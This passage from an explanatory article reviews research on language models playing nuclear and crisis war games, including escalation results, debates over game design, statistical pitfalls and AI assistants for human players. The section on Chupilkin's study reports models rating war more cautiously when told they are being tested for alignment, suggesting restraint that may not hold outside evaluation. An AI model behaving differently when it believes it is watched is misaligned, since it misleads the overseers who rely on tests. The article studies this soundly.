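People escalate in artificial games too, as they did in most games of SIGNAL. No people have played Payne's game, and SIGNAL is too different from it for a direct comparison, so his results can't show whether the models were more warlike than people would have been under the same rules.

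But the rules can't be the whole explanation, because the models behaved differently under the same rules. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear threats and alerts. That was the only game without tactical nuclear use. When Claude played itself, the first nuclear escalation came on turn 4 and the game was over by turn 7.

### Training text or the rules of the game?

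Panda and Reddie accept that Payne learned something about language models, but deny that he learned anything about how people would fight a nuclear war. They also think the escalation was predictable, because the classic books on nuclear strategy explain threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to calm a war down or live with defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. They express their doubts in private, so a model trained on published text learns about the threats but not those doubts.

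League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect instead that the game's design leads AI players to escalate. In their small border-dispute game, AI players used nuclear weapons only in the third version, which gave one side an explicit goal. The players also wrote their own moves, while Payne's models chose from a menu, which may help explain why the first two versions escalated less than his games.

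Results from several games fit the idea that instructions and rules matter.

| Game | What the instructions or rules favoured | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Taking more extreme action than the opponent | Used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of 21 games |
| League and Dawson, first two versions | Whatever aims the players set themselves | Avoided war |
| League and Dawson, third version | Settling the dispute on one side's terms | Used nuclear weapons |
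| Hogan and Brennen, two doves | Avoiding war at all costs | Fought in 1 of 20 runs |
| Hogan and Brennen, two hawks | National aims, even at the price of war | Fought in 14 of 20 runs |
| Wolfe | Pressure with a penalty for escalation | Stayed below open conflict |

The games used different models and scenarios, so the table can't show which explanation is right. Both could be, since an explicit goal may make a model look for ways to win, and most of the ways it learned from its training text may be threats. George Mason's GPT-4 was presumably trained on the same classics and still played cautiously, which suggests that the text alone doesn't make a model escalate.

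League and Dawson propose a direct test that would use one fixed version of one model in one scenario, and vary whether players have a set goal and whether they choose from a menu. They expect to need a few hundred runs. With 300 runs, half of them with a set goal, the experiment would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 16 percentage points in nuclear use. It would show how much goals and menus matter for that model, but would not test the role of training text. To test that, researchers could train copies of an open model on extra writing about restraint and see whether the copies play differently.

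League and Dawson also want games between models to count as war games, because they expect teams of people and AI systems to make strategic decisions in future. Panda and Reddie reject that label, but the disagreement is mostly about terminology. Panda and Reddie don't object to research on how models behave, and League and Dawson agree that games between models reveal more about the models than about how people would fight.

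In war games about AI, whether a language model can replace a human player matters more than usual for the role of the AI itself. In the AI Futures exercise, a language model might play that role more realistically than a person does, because it doesn't have to imagine being an AI. But it would still be playing a character with goals and abilities that aren't its own.

A model may also behave differently when it is told that it is being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Each model judged 32 scenarios ten times, with and without an extra sentence describing the task as a test of its alignment with human values. The sentence lowered the average rating from 21 to 7, and ratings fell for all 20 models.

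This is an example of measurement reactivity. The sentence also changed the models' priorities. The chance of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 models without it, while civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12 models with it. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support, and Chupilkin found no clear overall increase in the weight they gave to civilian deaths. Researchers seldom tell a model so bluntly that it is being tested, so the effect in an ordinary war game may be smaller. But if a model works out from the scenario that researchers are checking whether it is dangerous, its restraint may not last outside the game.

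### Why a thousand runs can be worse than twenty

Even if models behaved the same in every setting, running one many times would not make it a better substitute for people. League and Dawson compare a biased model to a scale with a butcher's thumb on it. Weighing the same steak a hundred times on that scale gives a precise weight that is still too high.

Suppose that real cabinets would order a shutdown in 50 per cent of crises like the attack on the power grid, and that a model playing the cabinet orders one 70 per cent of the time. After 20 runs, the researcher's 95 per cent confidence interval is about 50 to 90 per cent, which just includes the true rate for cabinets. After 1,000 runs, it is about 67 to 73 per cent, which excludes that rate. The extra runs give a more precise estimate of the model's behaviour, but a researcher who uses it as an estimate for cabinets will be more confident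 in a wrong answer.

Using several models helps if they err in different directions. But models learn from much of the same text, and in Solopova and colleagues' simulations they agreed with one another slightly more than they agreed with the students. If they all order too many shutdowns, their average will be too high. Varying the model, the prompt and the language can show how much a result depends on these choices, but only a comparison with people can reveal an error that all the models share.

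Runs may also differ less than they appear to. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier in the game. The model seems to have followed the historical record instead of responding to the situation. An AI crisis has no such record, but models' training data includes many stories about rogue AI, and a model that follows a familiar plot could produce the same ending hundreds of times.

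Researchers could still use models to decide which human games to run. They might try 50 variations of the power-grid scenario with AI players, find the three that change decisions most, and test those with officials. This would save a lot of the officials' time. The risk is that this screening would miss factors that affect only people, such as fatigue or deference to a retired general who speaks first.

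### Helping people play

Models look more useful when people make the decisions. In the George Mason game, GPT-4 suggested evacuation plans, humanitarian aid and a campaign against Chinese propaganda, none of which the human committee had considered. Committee members said afterwards that they would probably have considered such ideas, and often adopted them, if staff or an AI assistant had suggested them. But GPT-4 ignored some of the organisers' questions, so it would have needed supervision.

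The CIA has tried a similar arrangement with In-Q-Tel (IQT), which invests in technology for American intelligence agencies and built Snow Globe. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in April 2025 in which six people, each with an AI assistant, worked out a response to a geopolitical crisis. They chose from six characters, including a Pacifist, an Aggressor, a Tactician and a Strategist. Players used the assistants to understand the scenario, look up facts, compare options and draft recommendations.

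The players liked their assistants, rating the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average. Three-quarters said that their assistant had suggested something they hadn't thought of. It seems that only four of the six players answered the survey, since three-quarters of six isn't a whole number. All the respondents agreed that their assistant "seemed accurate", but that doesn't show that it was. Only one player, who had much more experience of writing prompts than the others, asked an assistant for its sources and reasoning.

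Expectations affected how people judged the assistants. In an earlier trial, the organisers used a small model that could run on their own computers. Players treated it like a search engine and became frustrated when it lacked information about current events. It also tended to recommend negotiation even when this didn't fit its character. The organisers switched to GPT-4o for the April game and gave players a guide with sample prompts. They also noticed that long answers put people off, even when the content was good.

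Models can also take over some of the organisers' work. Panda and Reddie suggest that models could write scenarios and injects, prepare answers to questions that players are likely to ask, and look for contradictions in a scenario before anybody plays it. This could especially help a control team that has to write the next round during a lunch break. A designer can reject a bad draft before players see it, so mistakes at this stage do little harm.

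Having a model adjudicate is riskier. Snow Globe prompts a model to combine the players' plans into a story of what happens next, and adding the instruction "Include unexpected consequences" is enough to make it invent events that nobody planned, such as riots. Hogan and Brennen say the system sometimes repeats earlier results or makes up plans that players never proposed. Players could spot a plan wrongly attributed to them, but they would find it harder to notice a bias such as always letting shutdown orders succeed. Organisers could have a human facilitator rule on the same moves separately and compare the results.

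Panda and Reddie suggest having a model search the notes taken during a game for patterns across groups and for moments when players' stated reasons didn't fit their decisions. RAND uses a tool like this for its economic games. An analyst could check such a tool by reading a random sample of the notes herself and counting the points it left out, especially those that only one group raised.

Giving players an assistant also changes what a game measures, because a person and a model now make the decision together. That may be realistic if future ministers take advice from AI, but researchers need to know how much the advice affected the decision. Players in the April game chose their own assistants, so somebody who already favoured force could have picked the Aggressor. If organisers instead randomly assigned a third of groups the Aggressor, a third the Pacifist and a third no assistant, they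 could measure how much an aggressive or pacifist assistant changes people's decisions.
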